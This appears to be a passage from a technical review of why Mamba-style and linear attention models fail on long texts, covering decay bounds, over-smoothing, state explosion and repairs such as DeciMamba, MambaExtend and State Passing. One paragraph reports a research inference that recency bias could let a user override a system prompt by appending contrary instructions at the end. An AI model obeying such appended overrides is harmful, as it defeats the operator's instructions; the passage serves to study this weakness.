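The entries in the last two rows behave almost the same on training sequences, so training does little to favor the slower one. The difference becomes important only on longer texts.

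This calculation assumes that the average step stays the same on longer texts, which may be too optimistic. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) added up the steps in each layer of Mamba 130M. In most layers, the sum grew in proportion to the length of the text. In layers 16 and 17, which read furthest back, it started small but grew exponentially, so the average step must have risen. In a version of the model trained to find passkeys, the steps in layer 16 marked the position of the passkey within the first 10,000 tokens and became noisy after that. Ben-Kish and colleagues suspect that too little information from the start of the text got through. If so, losing old content also disturbs the gate that controls how much is forgotten next.

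To measure how far back the model uses a text, they also averaged the distance from the last token to each earlier token, weighted by the earlier token's contribution to the output. This distance grew with the length of the text, but the share of the text that the model used fell sharply.

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied individual channels in Mamba 130M. Some channels used only nearby tokens. Others, which they call global channels, covered all 2,000 tokens of a training sequence but not all of a 16,000-token text. Local channels work at any length, so the global ones limit how well the model handles long texts.

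### The recency theorem

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that this fading is unavoidable in any layer whose state only decays. They define the influence of an earlier token as the size of the change in a later output when that token's input changes slightly. If the inputs stay within a bounded range and the layer's functions are smooth, the influence of token s on the output at token t is at most

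constant × α_max^(t−s)

where α_max is the largest retention factor that occurs in the layer. An old input can reach the later output only through the state, and every token in between multiplies the state by α_max or less. Computing the decay from the text does not change this, since the bound already uses the slowest decay. The theorem covers RetNet, Mamba and gated linear attention. It does not cover delta-rule models, which do more to the state than scale each entry.

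The theorem does not establish how soon the influence becomes negligible. If α_max were 0.999999, the half-life would be 693,000 tokens, and few texts would be long enough for the decay to matter. Measurements are more informative. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell linearly with distance, both before and during training. The untrained models had learned nothing from text, so the architecture and its starting values must cause at least part of the bias.

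Wang and colleagues then hid a false statement in long documents and asked two 7-billion-parameter models to retrieve it. Mistral, a Transformer, did equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral, which can process up to 256,000 tokens, did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning.

In another test, models read small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and sorted them into ten classes. Wang and colleagues replaced the first or last 32 pixels with noise.

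| Model | Accuracy on intact images | First 32 pixels corrupted | Last 32 pixels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 (an earlier state space model) | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise in the last 3% of the image reduces Mamba's accuracy almost to chance. Decay may not be the only reason, because noisy pixels could also cause unusually large steps or strong writes. H3 loses much less accuracy, so the strength of the recency bias varies a lot between designs.

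Wang and colleagues infer that a user might override a language model's system prompt by adding contrary instructions at the end of the text, because the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, comes at the start. They tested this kind of attack only on images, by replacing pixels with pixels from images of another class.

### When states become too similar

More layers can help a model use information from further back, because each layer can carry it part of the way. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers on sequences of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. On the longer sequences, performance improved with depth but levelled off at around 32 to 48 layers, and models with 64 or 72 layers did worse. On the shorter sequences, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16.

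They attribute the decline to over-smoothing, in which the states at different positions become so alike that later layers can hardly tell the tokens apart. A state that decays slowly resembles a running average, which changes little from one token to the next. For a text of T tokens, they proved that

largest difference between two states ≤ (1 − α_min^(T−1)) × largest difference between two encoded tokens

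where α_min is the smallest retention factor and an encoded token is B × x, the write before the layer multiplies it by Δ. Since the factor in brackets is below 1, the states differ less than the encoded tokens.

This bound is weak in practice. With α_min = 0.999 and 2,048 tokens, it guarantees a reduction of only 13%. With α_min = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is practically zero. The proof also requires that the retention factor and the step size add up to at most 1, which Mamba's released code violates at large steps. (At Δ = 2.13 and A = −1, they add up to 2.25.)

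Measurements of Mamba 1.4B provide better evidence. The differences between its token representations shrank rapidly in the deeper layers, and faster than in a Transformer of the same size. But this may not fully explain why the deepest models did worse, because at an equal number of parameters a deeper model is also narrower, which could itself hurt performance.

### Fixing one entry at 0 and another at 1

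A layer needs retention factors near 1 to keep old content and factors near 0 to prevent smoothing. But in over 60% of the channels that Wang and colleagues examined, the largest and smallest retention factors differed by less than 0.5.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, polarization, fixes the retention factors of two entries of the state, or channels, before training and leaves the rest learnable. The first channel has a factor of 1, so it never loses anything, and the last has a factor of 0, so it contains only the current token. They trained small Mamba models on associative recall with different numbers of key-value pairs.

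| Fixed entries | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4% | 81.8% | 36.0% | 72.1% |
| None | 4 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 33.5% | 71.6% |
| 1 only | 2 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 56.4% | 83.6% |
| 0 only | 2 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 36.6% | 72.1% |
| 0 only | 4 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| Both | 2 | 99.2% | 95.5% | 54.7% | 83.2% |
| Both | 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

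The entry at 1 helps even in a shallow model. The entry at 0 makes no difference with two layers, but with it a four-layer model does much better than a two-layer one. The ordinary model gains nothing from the extra layers. This fits the theory that over-smoothing limits deep models.

Mamba's formula already allows retention factors very close to 0 and 1, so the gain suggests that ordinary training fails to find useful values. Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment also suggests this, because their vector gates left many channels with almost no memory.

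The recall test doesn't measure performance beyond the training length, though. An entry that never decays keeps every write, so on very long texts the writes could interfere with one another. Polarization also has to be used during training, so it cannot repair an existing model.

### Skipping tokens with small steps

DeciMamba and LongMamba repair models that are already trained by removing tokens from the sum of step sizes. Suppose a text has 58,000 filler tokens with a step of 0.0005 and 2,000 important tokens with a step of 0.002. The steps add up to 33, so with A = −1, about 5 × 10^(−15) of the first write survives. The filler tokens write very little but contribute 29 of the 33. Without them, the sum is 4 and 1.8% of the first write survives.

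DeciMamba scores each token by its average Δ over all channels. In selected layers, it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens and discards the rest. Later layers keep fewer tokens than earlier ones. Ben-Kish and colleagues selected the layers that use information from furthest back, so that the layers that handle nearby text still receive every token. The model discards tokens only while processing the prompt, not while generating its answer.

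After training on 2,000-token texts, the ordinary Mamba 130M could find passkeys in texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, and the version with DeciMamba could find them in texts of up to 128,000. In another task, the models were trained to identify which of 11 documents answers a question.

| Documents in the prompt | Mamba | With DeciMamba |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 65.3% |
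| 100 | 5.7% | 37.0% |
| 160 (about 32,000 tokens) | 0.3% | 5.3% |

DeciMamba delays the failure but does not prevent it. The same was true when Mamba 2.8B used DeciMamba without extra training. Without DeciMamba, the model's score for summarising government reports fell from 24.8 on the shortest texts to 5.2 on the longest. With it, the score fell from 27.4 to 7.8.

LongMamba filters tokens only in global channels. A channel is global if its cumulative retention over the training length, averaged over the channel's entries, exceeds a threshold. When Δ falls below a cutoff in such a channel, LongMamba sets the retention factor to 1 and the write to 0, so the token leaves the channel unchanged. Other channels still process the token normally. Ye and colleagues set the cutoff for each channel and text length so that cumulative retention over the whole text roughly matches the channel's retention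 over a training sequence. Five sample texts were enough to estimate the usual distribution of Δ.

On books from the PG-19 collection, the perplexity of a modified version of Mamba 1.4B stayed below 20 up to 60,000 tokens. With DeciMamba, perplexity rose above 30, and the unmodified model passed 40 soon after 10,000 tokens. The next table gives average scores on LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks such as answering questions about documents and completing code.

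| Model | No repair | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | 8.4% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 8.2% | – | 17.3% |
| Zamba2 1.2B (a hybrid with attention layers) | 11.4% | – | 17.8% |

The thresholds for global channels raise doubts about why LongMamba works. The best threshold was 0.05 for Mamba-2, a half-life of about 460 tokens, and 10^(−30) for Mamba 1.4B, a half-life of about 20 tokens. A channel that forgets as quickly as the latter can hardly have carried information across a whole training sequence, so Mamba 1.4B's gain may come partly from filtering noise out of fairly short memories. Ye and colleagues also chose the thresholds on LongBench-E, the benchmark they report, which may inflate the scores slightly, although nearby thresholds gave similar results for Mamba-2.

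Both methods assume that a token with a small Δ will not be needed later. The layer computes Δ before it processes the question, so it may skip a detail that later becomes important. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss critical information. Both methods also depend on long texts being mostly filler. In a long list of names and telephone numbers, many tokens need a large Δ, so no filter can reduce the sum of Δ much without discarding facts.

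Skipping tokens does not increase how much the state can hold either. With LongMamba, Zamba2 found a single number hidden in 32,000 tokens of essays 73% of the time, up from 0% without it. But it scored less than 1% on two tests that require finding several values in a text of the same length.

### Rescaling the steps

MambaExtend keeps all the tokens and makes their steps smaller by multiplying Δ by a constant, which scales the sum of the steps by the same factor. For the entry in the first example, a factor of 1/30 would restore the 13.5% retention at 60,000 tokens.

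One factor for the whole model is too crude. For Mamba 1.4B at 32,000 tokens, the best uniform factor gave a perplexity of about 23.5. Azizi and colleagues had found that the sum of the steps differs greatly between layers, so they fitted a separate factor for each layer and kept all other weights fixed. They repeatedly changed all the factors slightly at random, compared the loss on 20 sample texts and moved the factors in the direction that lowered it.

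| Model | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | 4.34 | 260 | 6,304 |
| Mamba 1.4B with MambaExtend | 4.31 | 4.81 | 6.93 |
| Mamba-2 780M | 4.78 | 185 | 378 |
| Mamba-2 780M with MambaExtend | 4.59 | 5.56 | 5.00 |

These perplexities on the Pile show that a model can recover most of its predictive ability with only a few dozen new numbers. But Azizi and colleagues fitted the factors separately for each text length, so a user would have to know the length in advance or store several sets. On seven tasks from LongBench, a benchmark closely related to LongBench-E, the average score rose from 12.9% to 18.9% for Mamba 1.4B and from 10.9% to 16.9% for Mamba-2 780M.

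On passkey retrieval, Mamba 130M solved only 22.8% of the combinations of text length and passkey position with one factor per layer, but 91.4% with one factor per channel. DeciMamba solved 85.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights solved 71.4%. Using one factor per layer may have worked worse because it slows the layer's local channels along with the global ones. In Mamba 1.4B, MambaExtend solved 80.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 82.8%, a difference of one combination out of 35.

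Azizi and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba-2 780M on books with a training method designed for long texts. The fine-tuned model's perplexity at 64,000 tokens was 5.16, close to MambaExtend's 5.00, but it found only 5.7% of the passkeys. MambaExtend found 91.3%, though its factors were fitted to the passkey task.

### Changing A instead of Δ

Retention depends on the product of Δ and A, so dividing either by 30 slows forgetting equally. In the released code, dividing Δ also shrinks the write by a factor of 30, but dividing A does not. The table shows the effect of each change on the entry with A = −1 and Δ = 0.001, assuming B = 1.

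| Change | Strength of each write | Share of the first write left after 60,000 tokens | Combined weight of all writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | about 10^(−26) | 1 |
| Δ divided by 30 | 0.00003 | 13.5% | 0.9 |
| A divided by 30 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 26 |

Changing A leaves the strength of each write unchanged, but the state then grows far beyond its usual size. Changing Δ keeps the state near its usual size by weakening every write. The first state is exactly 30 times the second, so the choice affects how strongly the state as a whole contributes to the rest of the model, but not the balance between old and new content within it.

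In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) dispute that accumulated steps cause the failure. They point out that MambaExtend sometimes scaled Δ by factors above 1, which speeds up forgetting, and that this helped too. They attribute the failure to the range of decay rates set by A. Entries with retention factors near 1 let the state explode on long texts, while entries with factors near 0 let it vanish, and rescaling Δ doesn't correct this distribution.

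The first half of this argument has good support. For independent inputs, the average squared size of an entry is 1/(1 − α²) times that of a single write, which grows without limit as α approaches 1. In Mamba-2 1.3B, the largest measured state size grew from 131 at 1,000 tokens of mathematical text to 1,158 at 64,000. The second half rests partly on a mistake in an integral. As α approaches 0, the paper's general formula approaches 1, so the entry shrinks to the size of one write but does not vanish. The smallest measured states did shrink, from 0.0046 to 0.0005, but this theory does not explain why.

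Lu and colleagues adapted MambaExtend's procedure to fit one factor for A per layer, and compared the repairs on PG-19. Each cell lists perplexity at 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

| Method | Mamba 1.4B | Mamba 2.8B | Mamba-2 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.7 / 17.5 / 444 | 8.7 / 91.4 / 509 | 9.5 / 116 / 1,479 |
| DeciMamba | 11.5 / 19.8 / 28.5 | 11.3 / 18.3 / 26.5 | – |
| LongMamba | – | – | 10.1 / 11.6 / 13.6 |
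| MambaExtend (fitted Δ) | 4.7 / 3.6 / 1,648 | 4.3 / 5.3 / 60.0 | 4.3 / 5.0 / 27.5 |
| Same factor for A in all layers | 44.7 / 63.5 / 114 | 28.8 / 69.4 / 356 | 11.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 |
| Fitted factors for A | 5.3 / 6.9 / 19.1 | 4.4 / 8.9 / 40.0 | 4.4 / 3.3 / 4.7 |

In the original Mamba models, fitting Δ worked better at 16,000 tokens and fitting A worked better at 64,000, although DeciMamba had the lowest perplexity at 64,000 for Mamba 2.8B. In Mamba-2, fitting A was clearly better at both lengths. In the passkey tests, fitting Δ was slightly better in the smaller original models, and fitting A was better in the larger ones and in nearly all the Mamba-2 tests. On LongBench, Mamba-2 2.7B averaged 8.8% without a repair, 13.6% with fitted Δ and 15.0% with fitted A. Most of the difference between the two repairs came from two tasks that require combining facts from several documents.

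The perplexities in different rows of the comparison may not be measured in the same way. Fitting halves the perplexity even at 2,000 tokens, where the models work normally, whereas Azizi and colleagues found almost no change at this length on the Pile. For MambaExtend on Mamba 1.4B at 64,000 tokens of PG-19, Azizi and colleagues also report a perplexity of 16.12, about a hundredth of the 1,648 in the comparison. The single score of 1,648 is therefore weak evidence against rescaling Δ.

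It is also unclear whether scaling A works better than scaling Δ because it leaves the strength of the write unchanged. According to some captions in *Mamba Modulation*, the factor multiplies the logarithm of A's magnitude, which is the value the code stores. A factor of 0.5 would then change magnitudes of 16 and 0.25 to 4 and 0.5, so the fast entry would decay more slowly and the slow one more quickly. A single factor for Δ can't do this because it changes all of a layer's decay rates in the same direction. Fitting A could therefore help by narrowing the range of decay rates, as Lu and colleagues intended, whether or not the strength of the write matters.

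Their simplest experiment multiplied A by 2 or 3, which makes a model forget faster. This kept the perplexity of Mamba-2 2.7B from exploding on long texts, which suggests that this model's main problem was forgetting too little. The result also fits poorly with the idea that every model forgets too much.

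## Long-context failure from forgetting too little

Some recurrent models lose both the beginning and the end of a long text. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure to heads that forget too little. A model that forgets too quickly should lose the beginning but still recall the end.

### Losing what the model has just read

Chen and colleagues tested the released Mamba-2 models on passkey retrieval in contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. In contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, every model except the smallest retrieved nearly all the passkeys. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every model size, even for passkeys in the last few thousand tokens. Excess decay cannot explain this, because a recent passkey has had little time to decay. The models would have done better if they had discarded everything except the last 8,000 tokens.

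Prediction also fails on long inputs, where the loss climbs to about the level of random guessing even if the text consists only of newline characters.

It is unclear how far beyond their training length the models were when they failed. Chen and colleagues give the training length as 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, give 2,048 for the same models. If the second figure is right, the models handled four times their training length before failing.

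### Heads that keep nearly everything

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues recorded the recurrent state of Mamba-2 370M and plotted eight heads from one of its later layers. Once the text exceeded the training length, the variance of some heads rose sharply. In one head they examined more closely, a few channels had become very large while most stayed stable.

A few huge channels can shrink the others because the layer normalises its output. Suppose an output has 64 numbers of size 1 and one of them grows to 100. The layer divides by the root mean square, which rises from 1 to about 12.5, so the other 63 numbers shrink to about 8% of their usual size. A recent passkey may still be in the state, but very little of it reaches the next layer.

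Three of the eight heads exploded, and these three still retained most of the first token's write after 8,000 tokens. The share retained is above 80% in one version of the paper and above 99.7% in another, which implies half-lives of at least 25,000 and 1.9 million tokens.

However, the explosion may not start with weak forgetting. In the exploding heads, the write vector B grew sharply before Δ did, and Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to B. The layer computes B from the token's representation, so a disturbance in lower layers could make a head write too strongly. The later growth in Δ would by itself make the head forget faster. The measurements therefore link strong retention to the explosion but don't show which comes first.

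### Forcing the model to forget

Interventions on the trained models give better evidence. In one, Chen and colleagues multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The 0.9999 factor alone reduces a write to 44% of its original size after 8,192 tokens and to 4% after 32,768.

The intervention has a small effect within a training sequence but a large one on a long text. Without it, a head that never forgets accumulates the equivalent of 8,192 full writes over 8,192 tokens and 65,536 over 65,536 tokens. The intervention caps the total at 7,500 (10,000 × 0.75), so the state stays about as large as it was in training. Most of the benefit probably comes from the decay, since weaker writes shrink old and new content alike.

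Another intervention removes old content exactly. In a model that only decays and adds, the current state is the sum of two parts: what the last r tokens wrote, and what is left of the state from r tokens ago. Subtracting the second part leaves the first:

window state = S_t − (cumulative retention over the last r tokens) × S_{t−r}

For example, if an entry was 10 at the start of the window, 90% of that value remains, and the entry is now 15, then the last r tokens contributed 15 − 9 = 6. The model has to carry both the current and the older state forward, which doubles the resources needed to generate text. The method also works for RWKV-5, RWKV-6, RetNet and gated linear attention, but not directly for delta-rule models, where a single number can't describe how the old state has changed. The window is exact only within a layer, because the outputs of lower layers can bring in information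 from further back.

A third method shrinks the state whenever its size passes a fixed limit. In Mamba-2 780M, all three methods prevented the collapse on texts of more than 64,000 tokens without retraining. The size limit noticeably worsened predictions on shorter texts, perhaps because it changed the relative sizes of the heads.

These tests show that old content causes the failure, but not why. A windowed state contains only as many tokens as a training sequence, so the interventions also keep the state within the range covered in training.

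### A state too large for its training length

Chen and colleagues argue that the state is too large for the training sequences. If everything in a training sequence fits into the state, the model can predict well without learning what to discard. On a longer text, it keeps adding to a state that it never learned to clear. Mamba-2 has a larger state than Mamba-1, so it can train on longer sequences before it has to learn to forget.

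Chen and colleagues trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 on 512-token sequences and tested it at several stages of training. Early versions handled longer passkey texts without collapsing, while later ones collapsed on them despite doing better on short texts. This looks like overfitting, and they infer that forgetting weakens as training proceeds.

The inference rests on passkey scores, not on retention factors measured at each stage. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the median retention factor fell over training in most layers. Both can be true, because a few heads can learn to keep almost everything while the typical head learns to forget faster.

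Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found the same effect of long training. Their 85-million-parameter Mamba-2, trained on 1,024-token sequences, failed on longer texts only after training on more than about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount that the widely used Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of this size. A longer warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak, also made a small Mamba-2 perform worse beyond its training length. The failure therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the size of its state.

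A text of newline characters reliably triggers the collapse, even though it contains almost nothing to remember. This fits poorly with the idea that the state receives more information than it can hold. The writes themselves must be building up, whether or not they carry information.

### Two laws fitted to a few models

If the state is too large for short training sequences, longer sequences should prevent the collapse, and a larger state should need longer ones. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and looked for the shortest training length at which each model stopped collapsing. They fitted a straight line:

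minimum training length = 5.172 N − 4.469

Here N is the number of values, in millions, in the whole model's state, and the length is in thousands of tokens. The table shows the results of applying the line to their models.

| Model | Values in the state | Minimum training length from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 36M | 0.8 million | −300 tokens |
| 47M | 1.6 million | 3,800 tokens |
| 85M | 2.4 million | 7,900 tokens |
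| 130M | 4.8 million | 20,400 tokens |
| 370M | 12.9 million | 62,200 tokens |
| 780M | 19.3 million | 95,400 tokens |

The line gives a negative length for the smallest model, so it cannot hold for small states. The largest model, at 780M, collapsed at training lengths below 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train it on longer ones. The fit therefore stops at the 370M model, whose state is 2.7 times as large as the next largest, and this point largely determines the slope. The models also differ in depth and width, and the three smallest started from scratch while the others continued from released versions.

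The result also depends on how collapse is defined. A model counts as collapsed if its perplexity on a million newline characters rises above twice the highest value within its training length, a much harsher test than reading a long book. The training data also complicate the result, because 97.6% of the documents in the original collection had fewer than 4,000 tokens. Even after removing those, the researchers had to join separate documents to fill the longest sequences, and the joins may have taught the models to forget.

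The second law concerns recall. Chen and colleagues found that the maximum text length at which a model retrieved more than 95% of the passkeys grew exponentially with the size of its state. The 370M model reached nearly perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens after training only on ordinary next-token prediction.

They attribute the exponential growth to the number of configurations a state can take, which grows exponentially with its size. But a five-digit passkey carries only about 17 bits, and even the smallest of these states has 800,000 values, so storage can hardly be the limit. A more likely limit is how close to 1 the retention factors come on filler text, and this need not follow the same law in other models. The passkey scores are also unstable, and could differ greatly between versions with nearly the same loss. The researchers used these scores to choose the best version of each model.

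The linear law makes it plausible that larger states need longer training sequences. Neither law is precise enough to choose a training length for a much larger model or a different architecture.

RWKV-6 models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters also fail to predict long runs of newlines, but on passkey tests RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 degrade less severely than Mamba-2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the RWKV models' smaller states and different design may be responsible, but they did not vary the two separately.

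### States the model has never met

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a different explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. Training normally starts every sequence from an empty state, so a model learns to use only the states it reaches within one training length. If longer texts produce different states, the model has not learned to handle them well.

Effective Remembrance measures how strongly the start of a text affects a model's later predictions. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after the full text with those after the same text without its first t tokens. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. In a text of 8,192 tokens, leaving out even a short stretch at the beginning substantially changed the predictions of Mamba-2 1.3B. The metric does not show whether this memory is useful or harmful, but in ordinary text the next word rarely depends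 so much on words thousands of tokens earlier.

Their remedy is brief further training from a non-empty starting state. They compared four kinds of starting state. The table shows how the released Mamba-2 models predicted texts of up to 32,000 tokens after 100 steps of this training, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
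| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| Final state of another text | works | works | works |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | works | works | works |

The remedy worked better the more closely the starting states resembled real ones. Starting from the final state of another text, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call State Passing, works as well as continuing the same text. The model therefore only has to train on the kind of state that a long text leaves behind, not on the long text itself. Training for 500 steps on 2,048-token sequences was enough for texts of 128,000 tokens. State Passing also fixed the long-context failure in Mamba-1, gated linear attention and a small RWKV-6 trained on 256-token sequences.

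The state's size does not seem to be the problem in itself. In the original Mamba-2 130M, a few heads caused the spread of the state's values to almost double between tokens 2,048 and 8,192. After State Passing, the state was larger at almost every position, but its size stayed steady beyond the training length.

After the repair, the model can still retain information for much longer than a training sequence. Mamba-2 780M, fine-tuned with matched noise on 2,048-token texts, found every passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens. Keeping even 7% of a write over that distance requires an average retention factor of about 0.99999 per token.

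These results conflict with a strict reading of the linear law, which would require sequences of about 95,000 tokens for the 780M model. Chen and colleagues also started training sequences from the final states of earlier ones, usually in chains of 12, and some of their models still collapsed. But they tested on a million newlines, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested mostly on ordinary text, so the results are hard to compare.

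### What tests from 2026 add

The accounts are partly compatible, since weak forgetting can cause a long text to produce unfamiliar states. They differ on whether the model has to forget more or learn to use a state full of old content.

*Systolic Linear Attention* (Amirkhanyan and Cheng, 2026) provides the closest test. It trained hybrids with one full-attention layer after every seven Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers on sequences of 8,192 tokens. About 1% of the KDA channels learned retention factors very close to 1. The paper then limited the memory of these channels to 8,000 tokens, either by clamping them in the finished model or by imposing the limit throughout training. If the limit is defined in the usual way, as the time a write takes to fall to 37% of its initial strength, the highest allowed retention factor is about 0.99988, close to the forced decay in Mamba-2.

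The table gives results for models with 12.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured over the last 4,000 tokens of each text. The third column shows results for a test with eight hidden passkeys. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Perplexity, 8K text | Perplexity, 32K text | Eight passkeys, 32K text | HotpotQA, 64K text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
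| KDA | 10.46 | 12.45 | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| KDA, clamped after training | 10.53 | 10.26 | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| KDA, limited during training | 10.46 | 10.75 | 49.6% | 75.4% |
| Four retention factors per head | 10.46 | 10.19 | 56.6% | 77.9% |

The clamped model's row comes from a single training run, and the other rows are averages of two or three. But the effect was far larger in a model with 63 billion parameters, where clamping lowered perplexity at 32,000 tokens from 353 to 7.7 and raised the HotpotQA score from 27% to 82%.

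For the last row, Amirkhanyan and Cheng replaced KDA with their own layer, in which 64 channels share each retention factor. A more controlled pair of runs varied how many channels share a factor and kept the layer's other main features. Going from 256 factors per head to four lowered perplexity at 32,000 tokens from 13.39 to 11.34, with almost no change on ordinary validation text. Sharing probably makes extreme values less common because each factor has to suit 64 channels at once.

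This is strong evidence that a few very slow channels can ruin a model's performance on long texts. Because the clamp needs no retraining, the rest of the model must already have been able to handle the text. But the clamp also prevents unfamiliar states, so both accounts predict that it would work. The full-attention layers can find the passkeys once the recurrent layers stop interfering, so the gain in retrieval is not evidence that the recurrent layers remember better.

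Repeating State Passing with the forget gates frozen would show whether the model can recover just by learning to read unfamiliar states or must learn to forget. Measuring retention factors before and after ordinary State Passing would also help distinguish these explanations. No published study seems to have done either.

Weak forgetting does not always cause collapse. *OSDN* (2026) reports results for a DeltaNet, which has no decay, trained on sequences of at most 4,000 tokens. On a 20,000-token book passage, its perplexity was 20.1 on the second 2,000 tokens and 21.8 on the last 2,000. Perplexity changed less in models with decay. DeltaNet's increase may be small because erasing the old values stored under each new key limits how much accumulates.

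Erasure can also make a state explode. In *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found values above 10^36 in the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 during training on 64,000-token sequences. The model reads old content through a gated version of the key but subtracts it along the original key, and this mismatch can enlarge the state. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a failed run and switched off all writes after the first 64 tokens, the state kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed. An exploding state is therefore not proof that the retention factors are too high.

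### Why opposite repairs can both help

The fixes described in this section make models forget more, unlike the fixes for excessive forgetting. Both kinds can work on the same model because some of its heads forget too much and others too little.

Suppose a Mamba-2 layer has a slow head, which keeps 99.7% of a write over a training sequence of 8,192 tokens, and a fast head, which keeps 10%. The table compares their states at the end of a text eight times as long. "Combined weight" is the total weight remaining from all writes, where a new write normally has a weight of 1.

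| Setting | Slow head, combined weight | Slow head, first write left | Fast head, combined weight | Fast head, first write left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 8,200 | 99.7% | 3,200 | 10% |
| Eight times as long, no change | 64,800 | 97.6% | 3,600 | practically none |
| With forced forgetting (0.9999 and 0.75) | 7,500 | 0.1% | 2,000 | practically none |
| With Δ divided by 8 | 8,200 | 99.7% | 3,200 | 10% |

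Without a repair, the slow head holds eight times as much as in training, and the fast head has lost the beginning of the sequence. Forced forgetting repairs the slow head but doesn't restore the fast head's memory. Dividing Δ by 8 slows forgetting but also weakens the writes, so it returns both heads to their usual values and can prevent the slow head's overload. Slowing decay through A would make the overload worse, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that faster decay helped Mamba-2 2.7B.

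Which repair looks better depends on the test. Perplexity depends mostly on recent text, while retrieving a passkey depends on retention if it is near the start and on a state free of old content if it is near the end. Weaker writes especially hurt retrieval of a single sentence. Chen and colleagues found that multiplying Δ by the same constant everywhere lowered Mamba-2's passkey scores at every length, whereas Azizi and colleagues improved them with factors fitted to the task.

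Better recall of recent items is also weak evidence of excessive decay, because later writes can damage earlier ones even without decay. In the copying experiment of *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, DeltaNet, which has no decay, copied the older end of the sequence with 87.6% accuracy and the more recent end with 92.9%.

Further training can avoid the choice between the repairs. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), developers usually extend a model's range by continuing its training on longer texts, which requires a linear attention model to learn to keep more associations for longer. This lets the rest of the network adapt to a fuller state, unlike a change to a finished model. Muir's weighting of slow channels during reads from the state serves a similar purpose. The architecture also matters, since Lahoti and colleagues found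 that a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 predicted well beyond its training length while a comparable Mamba-2 got worse.

A model can need more forgetting at some tokens and less at others. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) asked two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find a person's number in a telephone book. The name came before the book, so the models could in principle ignore every other entry, and the size of the state should not have limited them. Yet accuracy fell as the book grew. Raising Δ only at the digits of the right number, which strengthens both forgetting and writing there, brought accuracy close to 100%, while lowering it there brought accuracy close to zero. The model then needs a low Δ at later entries to preserve the number.

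The models often failed to make this distinction in time. Yarden and colleagues could not tell from a token's internal representation whether it belonged to the right entry until nearly ten layers in, and they could not tell from the gates until several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.
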